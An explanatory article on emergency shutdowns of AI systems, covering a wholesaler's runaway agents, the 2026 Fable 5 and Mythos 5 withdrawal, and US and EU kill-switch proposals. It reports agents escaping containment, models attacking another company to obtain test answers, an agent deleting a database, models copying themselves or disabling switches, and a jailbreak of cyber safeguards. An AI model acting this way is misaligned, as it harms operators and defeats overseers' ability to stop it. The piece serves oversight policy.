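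The least disruptive remedy is to cancel the ordering agents' runs and revoke their access to the supplier's website. Staff can order by phone for a day while the 200 customer-service agents keep working. If the model's developer suspended the wholesaler's account instead, all 230 agents would stop. Disabling the model would also stop every other customer's agents.

The wholesaler controls both parts of this remedy, but someone on duty on a Sunday must know how to use them. If the wholesaler rents the agents from a software company, that company may hold the passwords, so the wholesaler needs the company's emergency number.

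To verify the stop, the wholesaler should ask the supplier whether orders are still arriving and check that the agents' use of the model has fallen to zero. If orders continue, the wholesaler can ask the developer to suspend the account. An agent that has escaped from a contained environment without its operator's knowledge is harder to stop. Feldgoise and colleagues think stopping one may require different owners to coordinate several broader actions at once.

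### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The closest real case of a whole-model shutdown followed a government order restricting who could use the models. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the models inside or outside the United States.

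Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, although the directive was aimed at only some users. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* reports that the company could not reliably restrict access by nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued the directive, and describes it as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

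The government's letter did not detail its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in cyberattacks. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known. It said other public models could find them too, though it had an obvious interest in playing down the danger.

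Customers lost access abruptly. According to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*, the software developer Simon Willison recorded a last successful request to Fable 5 before he began getting an error message instead of answers. Vercel, which passes its customers' requests on to AI models, suspended Fable 5 for all its users and told them it did not know "if or when" access would return.

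There appears to be no public count of the tasks the shutdown interrupted. Someone chatting with Fable 5 could ask another model the same question, but an agent could have been partway through an action. Suppose an agent had moved half of a company's files to a new server when its next request to the model failed. A copy command already running would have finished, but the agent could not have chosen its next step. A harness designed for this could have passed the saved conversation to Claude Opus 4.8, which was still available, and asked it to complete or reverse the move.

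Access returned on July 1, after 19 days. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the government never explained the controls.

### What the law and the proposals require

The European Union has already enacted a stop requirement, though companies do not yet have to comply with it. In the United States, the main measures are still proposals:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who could stop the system | How fast | Must companies test the stop? |
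|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, with duties starting in December 2027 | The person overseeing it | No time limit | Article 14 does not require it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in the US House | The Secretary of Homeland Security | No fixed deadline | No |
| California's recommendations | Not yet law | State officials | Immediately, in an emergency | Yes, by demonstrating a shutdown |

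Under Article 14, companies must design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that a person can oversee them and interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. The article protects against a fault in one system and gives no official the power to shut down a model everywhere. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as toys.

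The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. These companies would have to be able to suspend a single account, end all users' access, stop the model from producing output, and shut it down. Regulators would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version.

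The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm "as soon as practicable" that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance by audit, inspection or similar means. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day.

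The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to respond, and silence would count as a refusal. A mistaken order could therefore last a week before the Secretary had reviewed it. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

An order would require a "covered incident" to have already occurred. These incidents include unintended behavior that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million of damage, interference with a lawful shutdown, and a model's pursuit of a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, the last of these might cover the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, although the response would have to be proportionate. It is less clear that the definition would cover a jailbreak like the one behind the June directive, in which a user tricks a model into helping.

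The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Semafor reported that lawmakers introduced the bill in the same week that OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The models were trying to get the answers to a test of their hacking skills. A company could argue that such an attack was part of a test, but the bill defines adversarial testing as requiring a controlled environment, and these models had reached another company's systems.

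Two more House bills followed in September. According to *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026), the Stop Rogue AI Act would have the US standards institute develop standards and guidelines for controlling agents, and a Republican congressman introduced an AI Emergency Button Act nine days later. In November, three House members outlined another bill, the SAFE AI Act, with emergency powers against models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

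California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on September 18 that revived the idea of an AI shutoff from a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order only asked experts to consider a shutoff, and their recommendations came out on November 18. Under the recommendations, companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The Lost Coast Outpost (2026) adds in *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* that this power would apply when a company refused to act. Companies would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

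### Deciding when to pull the switch

The American AI proposals rely largely on officials' judgment, whereas a stock market's circuit breaker trips at a measured fall in prices. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, from Bureau of AI, a website on AI risk management, warns that without clear criteria, officials will have to interpret terms like "serious and immediate danger" under pressure. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests measurable thresholds instead, such as a model's ability to replicate itself without help. These would make decisions faster, but a model could still do great harm without crossing any of them.

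*The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a letter that OpenAI sent to members of Congress in September. OpenAI says its staff have 30 minutes to verify an alert about severe misbehavior, and that it is working toward fully automatic shutdowns. An agent deleting 10 records a second would delete 18,000 in that time. It is reasonable for staff to verify an alert before a shutdown that would affect every customer, but a program could pause the one suspect agent immediately while they investigate.

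Some software companies sell kill switches. Unleash advertises one that customers can use "the moment something misbehaves", without installing new code. The claim is plausible for a feature inside the customer's own program, but it comes from the vendor.

### Objections to shutting down a whole service

A developer can shut down only the copies it controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where the developer's shutdown switch has no effect. Semafor notes that a model might also copy itself across the internet or disable the switch, and that models have already tried both. Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Shutting down the original would still remove most of the model's computing power, and a large model that copied itself elsewhere would need another set of expensive chips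 to run on. The operator of those chips could disconnect them, but only after somebody found the copy.

Another objection is that a shutdown breaks services that depend on the model. Vercel's customers lost Fable 5 even though the dispute was between Anthropic and the government. According to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, large companies do not always know when a supplier's product uses AI, so they may find out only when the product fails. Many failures at once can also be worse than the same number spread over a year, as happened when Waymo's cars stopped in San Francisco.

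People could also misuse the switch. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* argues that requiring one would bring about the disaster it is meant to prevent. A control that can stop a service used by millions is an attractive target for hackers, and a government could use it to punish a company. Zafar reports that the June restrictions came after the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Without an explanation, outsiders could not tell whether the directive was a punishment. The AI Kill Switch Act would provide some protection by requiring a report to Congress on each order.

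Rehearsed, narrow shutdowns would avoid much of the damage to dependent services and make misuse less rewarding. Suspending one account by mistake does little harm, so staff can act quickly and apologize if they were wrong. Bureau of AI recommends recording how to disable each important system, who can do it, how long it takes and what else breaks, then running a live drill where feasible. A drill that tried to cut off only foreign users would have exposed the gap that turned the June order into a total shutdown, although few companies would have thought to try it.

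The broadest shutdown is harder to rehearse because a full drill would interrupt every customer. A developer could instead warn the remaining users of a model it is about to retire, shut the model down as practice, and see which of their services fail.
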